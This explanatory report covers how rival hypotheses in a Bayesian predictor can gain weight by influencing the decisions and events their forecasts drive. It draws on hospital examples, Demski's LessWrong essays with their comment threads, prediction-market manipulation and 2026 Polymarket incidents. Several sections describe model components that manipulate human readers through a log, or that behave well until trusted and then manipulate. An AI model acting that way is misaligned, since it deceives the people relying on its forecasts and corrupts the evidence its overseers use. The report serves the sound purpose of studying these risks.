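# How competing hypotheses can gain by influencing the decisions their predictions drive

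## What it means for hypotheses to compete and for predictions to be acted on

Many forecasting systems hold several models of the same thing at once. The system compares each model's forecasts with what happens, gives more weight to the models that do better, and reports a weighted average of their forecasts. Bayesian statistics is the standard way to do this, and it works well when the forecasts have no effect on events, as with forecasts of rain. But people usually want a forecast to help them make a decision, and that decision changes what happens next, including the evidence used to judge the models. A model can then gain weight partly because its forecasts led people to a decision whose results happened to favour it.

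### Forecasts in a hospital

Acting on predictions can cause trouble even when there is only one model. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that uses survival forecasts to decide who gets extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. ECMO is expensive and has serious complications, so the hospital withholds it from anyone whose forecast chance of survival is below 10%. A model built on records from 2015 to 2020 forecasts a 9% chance of survival for a patient with severe lung failure and an earlier stem-cell transplant. The patient goes without ECMO and dies. By 2025 every such patient has gone without it, and when the hospital retrains the model on the new records, the forecast drops to 0%. ECMO may meanwhile have improved enough to save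 some of these patients, but the hospital's records would not show it.

A routine accuracy check would not reliably catch the problem, according to *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's example, a cancer centre wants to cut back on palliative radiotherapy and reserves it for the patients with the best predicted survival, who are those with slow-growing tumours. Fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the centre treats the wrong group.

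Invented figures show what the check would find. Suppose the two groups are equally large, 60% of the slow-growing group survive six months with or without radiotherapy, and 40% of the fast-growing group survive with it but only 20% without it. Medical researchers usually measure how well a model separates survivors from non-survivors by how often a randomly chosen survivor had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen non-survivor, with ties counting half. The model scores 60% before the change and 71% afterwards. Its score rises because withholding radiotherapy causes more deaths in the fast-growing group, which widens the survival gap between the groups.

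A calibration check, which tests whether 40% of the people given a 40% forecast survive, would reveal a mismatch here. But researchers run that check much less often, and retraining would lower the forecast to 20%, which supports the exclusion. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in their setting, a model that is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it is useless for decisions. If each group's forecast matches its survival rate at both times, the new policy has not changed those rates. Their setting is narrow (one yes-or-no patient feature, one treatment, and an old policy of treating everybody or nobody), but the point about accuracy does not seem to depend on much of that.

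### Hypotheses, weights and the pooled forecast

In this example, the hospital chooses between treatments A and B using a predictor that contains two rival models. Each model is a *hypothesis*, which gives a probability for every possible outcome of every action the hospital might take. A hypothesis's *weight* is its current share of trust, and the weights add up to one. The *pooled forecast* is the weighted average of the hypotheses' forecasts. The figures are again invented.

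| | Weight | Chance of recovery under A | Chance of recovery under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 3/4 | 80% | 60% |
| Hypothesis 2 | 1/4 | 40% | 80% |
| Pooled forecast | | 70% | 65% |

The hospital also needs a *decision rule*, a procedure that turns pooled forecasts into a choice. The obvious rule is to pick the treatment with the highest pooled chance of recovery, which here is A.

Once the hospital has seen what happened to the patient, Bayes' rule changes the weights. It is simplest in terms of odds, the ratio of one weight to the other. If the hospital took action $a$ and saw outcome $o$, then

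$$\frac{w_1'}{w_2'} = \frac{w_1}{w_2} \times \frac{p_1(o \mid a)}{p_2(o \mid a)},$$

where $w_1$ and $w_2$ are the old weights, $w_1'$ and $w_2'$ the new ones, and $p_i(o \mid a)$ is the probability that hypothesis $i$ gave to that outcome under that action. The odds start at 3 to 1. If the patient recovers under A, the ratio of the forecasts is 80% to 40%, so the odds double to 6 to 1 and Hypothesis 1 has a weight of about 86%. If the patient does not recover, the ratio is 20% to 60%, and the odds fall to 1 to 1.

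The probability that the hospital would choose A isn't in the formula because it is the same under either hypothesis and cancels out. It is the same because the choice followed from forecasts and weights that the predictor already had. Bayes' rule therefore has no term that raises or lowers a hypothesis's weight for its part in the choice.

With any number of hypotheses the same rule reads

$$w_i' = w_i \times \frac{p_i(o \mid a)}{\bar p(o \mid a)},$$

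where $\bar p$ is the pooled forecast. A hypothesis gains weight exactly when it gave the observed outcome a higher probability than the pool did. How good its forecast was in absolute terms makes no difference. Giving 30% to something that happens is a gain if the pool gave it 10%, and giving 90% is a loss if the pool gave it 95%.

### The log score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence

Multiplying ratios over hundreds of patients is awkward, but logarithms turn the products into sums. The *log score* of a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, so it is zero for a forecast that was certain and right, and negative otherwise. Using natural logarithms, when a patient recovers under A, Hypothesis 1 scores −0.22 and Hypothesis 2 scores −0.92. The difference, 0.69, is the logarithm of 2, the factor by which the odds moved. In general, the logarithm of the odds between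 two hypotheses changes by the difference in their log scores, so a Bayesian predictor is in effect keeping a running total of log scores.

Any one patient can favour the worse hypothesis by luck, so it helps to know what happens on average. Let $q$ be the true probabilities of the outcomes and $p$ the probabilities in a forecast. The *Kullback–Leibler divergence* is the average log score that a forecaster loses by using $p$ when $q$ is true:

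$$D(q \,\|\, p) = \sum_o q(o) \log \frac{q(o)}{p(o)}.$$

The divergence is zero when $p$ equals $q$ and positive otherwise. A forecaster whose forecast has no effect on the outcome therefore does best, on average, by reporting the true probabilities. This property makes the log score a *proper scoring rule*. The divergence is infinite if $p$ gives zero probability to something that can happen. Similarly, if a hypothesis gives zero probability to an event that then happens, Bayes' rule permanently reduces that hypothesis's weight to zero.

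Suppose the true recovery rate under A is 70%. The divergence is 0.028 for Hypothesis 1, which predicted 80%, and 0.184 for Hypothesis 2, which predicted 40%. Each patient treated with A therefore moves the log odds towards Hypothesis 1 by the difference, 0.156, on average. Thirty patients at that rate would multiply the odds by about a hundred.

### The loop from forecast to evidence

For each patient, then, four things happen in order:

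1. The predictor pools the hypotheses' forecasts for A and for B.
2. The decision rule picks a treatment from the pooled forecasts.
3. The hospital sees how the patient does under that treatment. Nobody sees how the same patient would have done under the other one.
4. Bayes' rule changes the weights, using only the forecasts for the treatment given. The next patient's pooled forecast starts from the new weights.

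The third step differs from weather forecasting because each hypothesis makes two forecasts per patient, and only one is ever scored.

In the hospital example, suppose the true recovery rate is still 70% under A but is 80% under B, so that B is the better treatment. Hypothesis 2 is exactly right about B and badly wrong about A, while Hypothesis 1 is fairly close on A and too low on B. The pooled forecast favours A whenever the odds for Hypothesis 1 are above 2 to 1. Patients then get A, and their outcomes raise the log odds by an average of 0.156 per patient. When the odds are below 2 to 1, patients get B, and their outcomes lower the log odds by an average of 0.092 per patient. The hospital can therefore settle on either treatment, depending largely on what happens to the first few patients. If the odds start at 3 to 1, one early failure under A is enough to switch the hospital to B, whereas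 a run of early recoveries can leave it using the worse treatment indefinitely.

The hospital goes wrong because the pool has no hypothesis that is right about both treatments. Each hypothesis is just a fixed pair of numbers, and Bayes' rule handles the evidence it receives correctly. Adding a hypothesis that predicts 70% for A and 80% for B would, in this case, eventually lead the hospital to the better treatment. The change would be slow, because under A the new hypothesis would gain on Hypothesis 1 by only 0.028 per patient.

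### Where the question came from

The worry that competing hypotheses might gain by influencing events, and not only by predicting them, comes from a series of essays by the researcher Abram Demski on LessWrong, an online forum. The first essay, *Partial Agency* (Demski, 2019), examines why a learning system would optimise something through some channels of influence but not others. Demski calls this partial agency. The main example is belief. When a person's beliefs do not fit the world, we expect the beliefs to change, although changing the world would make the two match just as well.

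Demski argued that ordinary training produces this one-sidedness without anyone designing it. A neural network might be able to answer one question slightly worse in a way that makes a later question much easier. Training penalises the parts that made the first answer worse. When the easier question arrives, training rewards whatever parts answer it well, including parts that did nothing to make it easy. The manipulating parts therefore take the whole penalty but get only a share of the reward, so training tends to select against them. Wei Dai objected in the comments that this covers only influence on later questions. A capable enough system might still tamper with the current one, for instance by overwriting the place in memory that holds its error score. Demski agreed, and conceded that ignoring later questions may be a weaker condition than not trying to influence the world at all.

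The series returned to the problem in a short story, "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", in which people argue about what a machine that is supposed only to make accurate predictions will really do. An intern points out that several different predictions might each come true if announced, so the machine would somehow have to choose among them. A mathematician doubts that training would settle on any such prediction. An economist compares the machine to a prediction market, where a trader can profit by causing an event that nobody else expects. Demski wrote two days later that the ending was partly meant to leave all of them wrong, because the subject is so complicated.

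"Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction", the last of the six posts in Demski's sequence *Partial Agency* (2019), applies the economist's idea to a predictor made of hypotheses. The LessWrong topic page *Myopia* dates the first post in the sequence to 27 September 2019, the parable to 15 October and "Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction" to 14 February 2020. In that last post's main example, the hypotheses have a *side channel*, a way to affect the world other than through their forecasts. The side channel is a diagnostic log that people read.

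A reader Demski calls Daniel K asked whether the side channel was necessary, or whether the same thing could happen in the standard case, where an agent chooses actions by their expected value. Demski answered that it could happen there too, but that the results are messier and illustrate the problem less well. Daniel K thought the standard case was worth spelling out because it might count against Bayesian reasoning in general, or against the principle that every logically consistent hypothesis deserves some non-zero weight. The post itself says only that analogous problems arise when predictions can influence events.

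Another commenter, Pattern, suspected that the problem was bad implementation, and that a system like this contains "players" more than hypotheses. Demski replied that real systems always leak information somehow, and that the argument does not need a leak if people use the predictions to make complicated decisions. Demski thought the interesting question was what a *good* implementation would require, which the thread leaves open.

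Another, more basic objection was that a hypothesis in probability theory is static, so it can't "want" a better score. Demski replied that in a working system with a rich enough stock of hypotheses, each may be a piece of code that does all sorts of things. Saying that a hypothesis "wants" a better score is then shorthand for selection, since the code that ends up with weight tends to be code whose behaviour happened to raise it. Some of that code might predict how people will use its forecasts and adjust them accordingly, which would make it a *strategic hypothesis*. The two-treatment hospital shows that part of the problem can arise without strategic hypotheses.

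### Three routes of influence

A hypothesis can affect the evidence that later judges it in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

One way a hypothesis can influence decisions is through a side channel. If the hospital's predictor keeps a log of comments from each hypothesis and doctors read it, a comment can change what the doctors do even if no forecast changes. Closing or ignoring the log would block that particular channel.

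Forecasts can also affect the choice of action. They help determine whether the hospital gives treatment A or B, and therefore which forecasts are scored, even if the chance of recovery under each treatment stays the same. In this report, *steering* means that a hypothesis's forecasts change the choice of action in a way that raises the hypothesis's own weight.

The remaining route is people's reaction to the forecast, which changes the probability of the event it predicts. Researchers call this performative prediction. Balcarcel and colleagues give the example of a model that predicts a dangerous fall in blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and steroids, which prevent the fall, so the model appears to have overestimated the risk, and it looks less accurate the more effective the treatment is.

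The wording of a forecast can affect which route is at work. In the ECMO case, "this patient has a 9% chance of survival" leaves the treatment open, so if doctors react to the forecast by withholding ECMO, they can push the true figure down towards 9% or below it. "This patient would have a 9% chance of survival with ECMO" specifies the treatment, so withholding ECMO doesn't affect whether the forecast is right. Balcarcel and colleagues recommend this second kind of forecast, which they call "prediction under intervention", ideally built on data from randomised trials. Such forecasts keep a hospital from mistaking the effects of its own policy for facts about its patients. But a hospital that never gives ECMO to these patients can't learn from them whether the 9% was right.

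## Why a hypothesis gains when its rivals are surprised

In Demski's "Bayesian Evolving-to-Extinction", a hypothesis can change what people do through a diagnostic log. Demski's example is a stock tip, which readers might react to. Nobody scores the log itself, but what people do after reading it becomes part of the evidence that determines the hypotheses' weights.

A hypothesis's weight depends on how accurate it is relative to its rivals. Demski points out that if a hypothesis used a message in the log to make the world more orderly, events would become easier for many hypotheses to forecast. If they all improve by the same amount, the ratios between their forecasts don't change, so their weights don't either.

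If the message instead leads people to do something that no other hypothesis predicted, the hypothesis that wrote it scores well and the others score badly, so it gains weight at their expense. Demski concludes that the hypotheses that eventually dominate are those that make events as hard as possible for the predictor to forecast, while still letting at least one hypothesis forecast them. Demski also assumes that people give more attention to log entries from hypotheses with more weight, so after one success, they give more attention to that hypothesis's next message.

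### Ten hypotheses and one log entry

Suppose a hospital's predictor contains ten hypotheses, each with a weight of 0.1. Among other events, it forecasts the sudden closure of a particular ward, event E. All ten hypotheses correctly give E a probability of 1%. Then one of them, M, writes in the log that the ward's air supply may be contaminated. The message raises the chance of a closure to 50%, and M changes its forecast to 50% while the other nine stay at 1%.

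The pooled forecast is now $0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times 0.01 = 0.059$, or 5.9%. M's weight rises to $0.1 \times 0.5 / 0.059$, about 0.85, if the ward closes, and falls to $0.1 \times 0.5 / 0.941$, about 0.05, if it stays open. The table also gives the log loss, which is the log score with its sign reversed, so lower is better.

| | Ward closes | Ward stays open | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of M | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
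| Weight of each rival | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| Log loss of M | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Log loss of each rival | 4.61 | 0.01 | 2.31 |
| Log loss of the predictor | 2.83 | 0.06 | 1.45 |

Before the message, every hypothesis and the predictor had an average log loss of 0.056. The predictor's average loss is now about 26 times that. M's own forecasts have also become much worse, because a coin toss is hard to forecast even for someone who knows it is a coin toss. M gains weight only because its rivals' forecasts have worsened more.

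M's message is a gamble, since M loses about half its weight half the time. If the chance of a closure were 5.9%, as the predictor estimates, the gamble would be fair, and M's average weight afterwards would still be 0.1. But the true chance is 50%, which only M forecasts, so M gains weight on average.

If M keeps doing this and the staff keep reacting in the same way, M's weight approaches one, the pooled forecast approaches 50%, and the predictor's loss settles at 0.69 per round. A well-known guarantee for Bayesian predictors limits the predictor's total log loss to at most the logarithm of 10, about 2.3, more than M's, however many rounds there are. This is because M started with a tenth of the weight and its weight can't exceed one. The predictor therefore soon does almost as well as its best hypothesis, but this helps little because that hypothesis now has a loss twelve times as high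 as each of the ten hypotheses had before M started writing in the log.

The example also suggests a qualification to Demski's conclusion, because a hypothesis can gain by making the world more predictable if its rivals' forecasts don't reflect the change. M gains from the gap between its forecasts and its rivals' forecasts, and disorder is only one way to create that gap. Suppose all ten hypotheses correctly give an event a 50% chance, and M's message then raises the chance to 99%. If every hypothesis adjusts its forecast, no hypothesis gains. If only M adjusts, its weight rises to 0.18 on average, while the predictor's loss falls slightly, from 0.69 to 0.60.

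M still gains more from events that surprise its rivals. M's average gain in log odds over a rival is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the rival's forecast from the true probability. If M can make an event certain, that gain is $\log(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the rival gave the event. The gain is 0.69 for an event the rival put at 50% and 4.61 for one it put at 1%. These figures don't account for how hard either event is to bring about, which in practice would matter a great deal.

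### The toxic gas gene

Demski compares the predictor to natural selection, using the example of a "toxic gas gene" that makes the air harder for all animals to breathe, but slightly less so for its carriers. The carriers are worse off than before the gene appeared but better off than their neighbours, so they leave a larger share of the next generation and the gene spreads. M is in the same position as the carriers.

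The comparison comes from a 2007 essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Evolving to Extinction*, on the site Read the Sequences. Yudkowsky explains that selection acts on how common a gene is compared with its alternatives, so a gene can spread while harming the species. One example is a gene on the male sex chromosome of some mice. A male that carries it has only sons, all of them carriers, so the gene leaves twice as many copies as the ordinary version. It keeps this advantage even as females become scarcer. Yudkowsky reports speculation that the gene stays rare only because mice live in separate groups, and the groups it takes over die out.

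Some yeasts carry genes that resemble the toxic gas gene even more closely. The Stowers Institute for Medical Research describes a family of genes called *wtf* that destroy the spores that do not inherit them. If a yeast cell makes four spores and two inherit the gene, destroying the other two halves the yeast's offspring and adds no carriers, but it raises the carriers' share from half to all.

The analogy to evolution is loose in two ways. First, a predictor can't die out, because the weights of its hypotheses always add up to one, and Demski admits that the title is hyperbole. Second, and more importantly, evolution keeps producing new variants through mutation. Demski's predictor has a large but fixed number of hypotheses, so Bayes' rule can give more weight to a manipulative hypothesis that is already there but can't create one.

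### Selection without strategy

Demski answered the objection that a static hypothesis can't "want" a better score by pointing to selection. M, for example, could consist of just one fixed sentence and one fixed number, with no machinery for planning.

But a fixed M does badly under Demski's assumption about attention. If nobody reads M's message, the ward's chance of closing stays at 1%, so M's forecast of 50% is far too high, and its odds against each rival fall by nearly half per round on average. With the figures above, M gains in the long run only if people act on its message more than about 28% of the time. A hypothesis that starts with a weight of one in a million would have very few readers, so it would probably lose almost all of that weight before it had any influence.

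A program could avoid this problem by forecasting 1% like everybody else until it had enough weight for people to read its messages, and only then starting to manipulate them. Such a hypothesis would be strategic, because it would have to model how the predictor turns forecasts into weight and weight into attention. Selection alone seems to be enough when people read all the log entries from the start, but when they favour hypotheses with more weight, the argument holds only if the manipulative hypothesis is strategic or very lucky.

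In the comments, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger raised much the same question about neural networks, which some people think of as bundles of competing hypotheses. Hubinger wondered whether part of a network could come to manipulate people through a log by accident, or whether that would take deliberate deception. Hubinger thought the problem may be no worse than ones researchers already worry about if it takes deception, but could be serious in its own right if it doesn't.

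A commenter, Ofer, doubted the stumbling version. If part of a network writes random text in the log and this happens to make later events harder to predict, Ofer saw nothing that would cause training to favour that part. Hubinger replied that it would be enough for the part to predict its own random text better than its rivals do, which it should if it generates the text. Suppose the predictor has to forecast the next letter in the log, and M picks that letter with a random number generator whose settings only M has. M gives the right letter a probability of 100%, and the other nine hypotheses each give it 1 in 26. M's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.74 after one letter.

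Hubinger conceded that this works only if the log is part of what the predictor has to forecast. If the text matters only through its effect on human readers, M also has to forecast how they will react, and knowing what it wrote may not help much with that. So Ofer's doubt seems right for the hospital, unless M contains a decent model of the staff.

Bayes' rule updates a hypothesis's weight only on its forecasts, so M gains nothing if it writes its warning but leaves its own forecast at 1%. If a second hypothesis can read the log and also forecasts 50%, it gains exactly as much as M without influencing anyone. The two would then have an average weight of 0.26 each, well below the 0.45 that M gets alone. A predictor that contains many hypotheses with good models of log readers would therefore give manipulators much less of an advantage.

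Vaniver, another commenter, raised a more fundamental doubt about whether any of this is a fault. Vaniver argued that if a hypothesis does unusually well, it must contain information about the world that the others lack, and a good predictor should give it more weight. Vaniver made an exception for information that the hypothesis itself created, comparing this to writing a story and then winning a trivia contest about it.

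The exception covers M. An honest hypothesis that accounts for real contamination in the air supply might also forecast a 50% chance of closure. If its forecasts and the outcomes are the same as M's, Bayes' rule gives it the same weight. The two differ in what would have happened without them. Without the honest hypothesis, closure would still have had a 50% chance and the predictor's average loss would have been 2.31, so including it lowers the loss to 1.45. Without M, the loss would have been 0.056. Bayes' rule can't distinguish the two cases because it uses only the forecasts and what actually happened.

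One possible fix is for the hospital to get rid of the log. Pattern, who blamed bad implementation, added that logs are meant to provide transparency, and that real transparency would probably prevent manipulation. Staff who could see why M wrote its warning would presumably ignore it. Demski answered that diagnostic logs are a lot to give up for a well-behaved predictor.

### Traders in place of hypotheses

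Demski says that the argument closely resembles a known problem with prediction markets, in which people trade tickets that pay out if some event happens. The resemblance is exact if traders bet in a particular way. Suppose that every trader spends all of their money on tickets and divides it among the possible outcomes in proportion to the probabilities they believe in. A ticket pays one dollar if its outcome happens. For the market to pay out exactly what it took in, the price of a ticket on outcome $o$ has to be $\bar p(o)$, the average of the traders' probabilities, with each trader counted by their wealth. A trader with wealth $w_i$ who gives $o$ a probability of $p_i(o)$ then buys

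$$\frac{w_i \, p_i(o)}{\bar p(o)}$$

tickets on it, and this is also the trader's wealth in dollars if $o$ happens. It is the same formula as Bayes' rule, with wealth in place of weight. If M is a trader with 10 of the 100 dollars in the market, M spends 5 dollars on closure tickets at 5.9 cents each and ends up with 85 dollars if the ward closes.

The problem is worse with real traders, because they don't have to spread their money around. Demski pointed out in an earlier post, *Futarchy Fix*, that someone who can reliably make an event happen gets back $1/p$ times their stake, where $p$ is the market's price for the event. Demski called this the *entropy-market problem*, because the market in effect pays people to cause disorder. It is also known as the assassination-market problem, because a market on how long a public figure will live offers a large reward to anyone who can arrange an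 early death.

The market also rewards causing an unlikely event more than preventing it. If the market price implies a 1% chance of a killing, an assassin who bets on it turns one dollar into a hundred. A bodyguard who bets that the target will survive pays 99 cents for a ticket worth one dollar, a profit of about 1%. *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World (Predict-O-Matic Problems)* quotes nonviolent examples from the economist in Demski's parable of the Predict-O-Matic. You could bet that the streets will be full of jelly beans and then fill them, or bet against your own company while ruining it. The economist says this is basically why we need rules against insider trading.

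Other traders can learn to expect manipulation. If they push the price of the event up to 50%, forcing the event only doubles the manipulator's money. But manipulation can then make the price less informative, as Chakraborty and Das (2014) found in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*. In their model, Alice and Bob each have some private information. They trade one after the other in a market that opens at a price of 0.5, and then each casts a vote of 0 or 1. The market pays out the average of the two votes. Alice always trades, but Bob may not, in which case he votes according to his private information.

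Traders vote for the outcome that pays them most. If Alice pushes the price up, she then votes 1 whatever her private information was. If Bob trades as well, his best vote depends only on the price she set. When the market pays traders by the log score and Alice sets a price between 0.5 and 0.8, Bob does best to push it to 1 and vote 1 with her. If she sets it above 0.8, too little profit remains for him in doing that, so he does better to vote 0, which lowers the average vote to 0.5 and makes Alice's trade a bad one.

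When Alice thinks Bob is likely enough to trade, she therefore sets the price at exactly 0.8 (or 0.2, if she expects his information to point the other way). She takes about two thirds of the profit and leaves him the rest. Her price is almost useless as a forecast, since it is the same for a wide range of beliefs. If Bob is unlikely to trade, Alice has to guess how he will vote, and her price is her true estimate of the result. Even a small chance that Bob will trade can be enough for them to collude. In one of Chakraborty and Das's examples, which uses a different scoring rule, they do so whenever that chance is above about 5%.

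The paper describes two equally powerful players as a worst case, and that setup is even further from a predictor with thousands of hypotheses. But the model shows that traders who fully understand the situation don't necessarily cancel out each other's manipulation.

### Two ways to shrink the reward

*Futarchy Fix* takes its name from futarchy, the economist Robin Hanson's proposal to let prediction markets make government decisions. Another well-known difficulty with futarchy is that traders get their money back when the government doesn't adopt the policy they bet on. Demski's two repairs address only the entropy-market problem, by changing how much money a bettor has to put up.

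The first makes people who bet on an unlikely event lock away extra money, which they get back whatever happens. For an event with a price $p$ below a half, the extra amount is $1 - 2p$, so the total stake is $p + (1 - 2p) = 1 - p$, which is also what it costs to bet against the event. If somebody shifts the event's probability by a small amount $x$ in either direction and bets accordingly, their expected return is $x/(1-p)$, so small pushes in one direction are no longer more profitable than small pushes in the other.

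The second repair keeps the locked money and also lends money to people who bet against the event. At a price of 1%, they borrow 98 of the 99 cents that a ticket costs. If the event doesn't happen, they collect a dollar, repay the loan and have doubled the one cent they put in. If it does happen, they still owe the 98 cents.

| Event with a price of 1% | Stake and profit from forcing it | Stake and profit from preventing it |
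|---|---|---|
| Ordinary market | 1 cent, 9,900% | 99 cents, 1% |
| Locked money only | 99 cents, 100% | 99 cents, 1% |
| Locked money and loans | 99 cents, 100% | 1 cent, 100% |

Under the second repair, anyone who can control an event doubles their money whatever the price, so the assassin and the bodyguard now get the same percentage return.

Outside lenders can undo the first repair. Because a bettor is certain to get the locked money back, a lender can safely advance it for a small fee. The assassin then has only about a cent of their own at stake and can make almost a hundred times that, as before. The second repair is somewhat harder to undo. One side locks up exactly the amount that the other side borrows, so the market can lend the locked money directly to the borrowers. If they don't repay, the people who locked up the money lose it, so it is poor security for a loan and outside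 lenders have a reason not to advance it. Demski presents this as an improvement, not a complete fix.

Both repairs also reduce the reward for people who honestly spot an unlikely event before the market does, and traders who dislike the terms may go to an ordinary market instead. Forcing an event is still profitable, though less so. Demski deliberately leaves out how difficult an event is to cause, and a commenter on the post proposed modelling that separately. A bettor who raises an event's probability from $p$ to $q$ gets back $q/p$ times their stake on average, so manipulation is worthwhile when the profit exceeds the cost of changing the probability. Peng Shi, Vincent Conitzer and Mingyu Guo addressed the same problem through the payment formula, using "principal-aligned" scoring rules that remove a forecaster's reason to harm whoever asked for the forecast.

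Such a repair might be easier to use in a predictor, since hypotheses can't borrow weight from outside. The equivalent would be a limit on how much weight a hypothesis can gain from one event. In the hospital, M's weight grew by a factor of 8.5 when the ward closed, and a rule that let it at most double would have limited it to 0.2. The same rule would also limit the honest hypothesis when it was right about contamination, so the predictor would learn more slowly from true surprises.

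### A weather sensor and a missile report

Two incidents in 2026 suggest that the incentive is strong enough to move real people. Both involved Polymarket, a large online prediction market.

On 15 April a temperature sensor at Charles de Gaulle Airport in Paris recorded a sudden spike. Polymarket used that sensor to settle bets on the city's highest temperature of the day, and its odds had put the chance of such a high reading at less than 1%, according to Engadget's *Someone allegedly used a hairdryer to rig Polymarket weather bets* (2026). An anonymous trader had bet 119 dollars on that outcome and made a profit of 21,398 dollars, as Michigan Public reported in *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026). The profit was about 180 times the stake, which implies that the trader paid just over half a cent for each dollar of payout.

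No other weather station in the area recorded the spike, and the bet was 20 times the size of the trader's usual ones. The trader deleted the account after local meteorologists ruled out a natural cause. Météo-France, the national weather service, inspected the station and then filed a tampering complaint with the airport police, according to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026). People on betting forums suspected a lighter or a battery-powered hairdryer. In late April the police were still investigating, and nobody had shown that the trader was responsible. Polymarket switched to a sensor at another airport. In July France's gambling regulator ordered internet providers to block the site (Mamudi, *France blocks Polymarket citing weak integrity*, 2026).

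If someone did heat the sensor, they changed only the record of the weather. The other incident also involved a record, and the evidence of pressure is much more direct. Emanuel Fabian, the military correspondent of the Times of Israel, reported that an Iranian missile had hit open ground near Beit Shemesh on 10 March. Bettors had staked more than $14 million on whether Iran would strike Israel that day, and under the market's rules an intercepted missile did not count. The people who had bet "No" therefore needed Fabian to report instead that only fragments had fallen.

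*Gamblers trying to win a bet on Polymarket are vowing to kill* (Fabian, 2026) describes what followed. Strangers wrote asking for a correction, and somebody circulated a faked email in which Fabian agreed to make one. A journalist at another outlet passed on a similar request from an acquaintance, who turned out to have money on the market and offered the journalist a share of the winnings. Death threats came next, some of which mentioned Fabian's family and a loss of $900,000. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *A journalist reported a missile strike. Then came the death threats* (2026) notes that The Washington Post reviewed one of the threatening messages. Fabian refused to change the report and went to the police. Polymarket condemned the threats and said it had banned the accounts involved.

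The Paris trader's return fits the $1/p$ pattern closely. The people who threatened Fabian had a more ordinary motive. They already had large sums at stake and were trying not to lose them, whatever price they had bet at.

These people had motives and opportunities that a hypothesis may well lack. They wanted money, could choose which events to bet on and how much to stake, and could send threats or perhaps heat a sensor with a hairdryer. A hypothesis in a hospital's predictor can do none of this unless someone has built it as a program that plans and given it a way to reach people. If the hospital takes away the log, the hypothesis has only its forecasts, which the hospital still uses to choose treatments.

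## How a forecast can steer a decision to its own advantage

Suppose the hospital gets rid of the diagnostic log, and each treatment works as well as it did before, whatever the hypotheses forecast. A hypothesis can still gain weight if its forecasts lead the hospital to choose a treatment whose results the other hypotheses predict poorly.

### The expected gain from each action

When the hospital takes action $a$ and sees outcome $o$, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of hypothesis $i$ by $p_{ia}(o)/P_a(o)$, where $p_{ia}$ is the hypothesis's forecast for that action and $P_a$ is the pooled forecast. If the true probabilities are $q_a$, the logarithm of the weight changes on average by

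$$\sum_o q_a(o) \log \frac{p_{ia}(o)}{P_a(o)} = \sum_o q_a(o) \log \frac{q_a(o)}{P_a(o)} - \sum_o q_a(o) \log \frac{q_a(o)}{p_{ia}(o)}.$$

The two sums on the right are Kullback–Leibler divergences, so

$$\text{expected gain of } i \text{ from } a = D(q_a \,\|\, P_a) - D(q_a \,\|\, p_{ia}).$$

This is the pool's error on the action minus the hypothesis's own error.

A hypothesis can expect to gain at most the pool's error on an action, and it can expect that much only if it is exactly right. If the pool is already right about an action, no hypothesis can expect to gain from it. The formula has no term for how good the outcomes are, so swapping "recovered" and "died" throughout would not change any hypothesis's gain or loss. A hypothesis therefore gains most from actions where it is right and the pool is wrong, however bad those actions are for patients.

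### A wrong forecast that pays

In a new version of the hospital example, treatment A cures 70% of patients and treatment B cures 30%. The predictor contains two hypotheses, G and S, with equal weights. G predicts A's cure rate correctly but overestimates B's. S predicts B's cure rate correctly but predicts that A cures almost no one.

| | Chance of recovery under A | Chance of recovery under B |
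|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70% | 30% |
| G | 70% | 50% |
| S | 5% | 30% |
| Pooled forecast | 37.5% | 40% |

The hospital picks B, the treatment with the higher pooled forecast. The recovery rate is therefore 30%, when it could have been 70%. The next table gives the errors and expected gains for both treatments in nats, the units of the natural logarithm.

| | If the hospital gives A | If the hospital gives B |
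|---|---|---|
| Error of the pool | 0.217 | 0.022 |
| Error of G | 0 | 0.082 |
| Error of S | 1.502 | 0 |
| Expected gain of G | +0.217 | −0.061 |
| Expected gain of S | −1.285 | +0.022 |

Under B, the log of S's weight rises by 0.022 per patient on average and the log of G's falls by 0.061, so the log odds move towards S by 0.082. S's gain is small because the pool's forecast for B is only slightly wrong. S also avoids a much larger loss, because a single patient treated with A would lower the log of its weight by 1.285 on average.

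All of this results from S's forecast for A. If S had correctly put A at 70%, the pooled forecasts would have been 70% for A and 40% for B, and the hospital would have given A. Neither hypothesis could then have gained on the other, because they would have agreed about A. Being wrong about A helps S because the hospital then doesn't give A and so never discovers the error.

The hospital's accuracy figures would show no problem. As S gains weight, the pooled forecast for B approaches 30%, and 30% of patients recover. If the hospital had settled on A with a forecast of 70%, its average log loss would have been the same 0.61, because an event with a 30% chance is as hard to forecast as one with a 70% chance. The guarantee that a Bayesian predictor does almost as well as its best hypothesis also still holds. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) prove it in *Learning Performance of Prediction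 Markets with Kelly Bettors* for any sequence of events, even one that an adversary chooses, so it holds here even though the forecasts influence the events. As long as the hospital gives B, the predictor's total log loss will never exceed S's by more than $\log 2$, or 0.69. But the guarantee covers only forecasts that are scored, so it doesn't apply to the forecasts for A.

### The weight that S needs

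If S has weight $s$ and G has the rest, the pooled forecast is $0.7 - 0.65s$ for A and $0.5 - 0.2s$ for B. B has the higher forecast only when $s$ is above 4/9, or about 0.44. Below that, the hospital gives A, and the log odds move against S by 1.5 per patient. If S and G each start with weight one half, S is only just above the threshold.

If B fails on the first patient, which has a 70% chance of happening, S's weight rises to 0.58 and the hospital keeps using B. If B succeeds, which has a 30% chance, S's weight falls to 0.375 and the hospital switches to A. Keeping B after it fails is less absurd than it sounds, because the failure is evidence for S, which rates A even lower than B.

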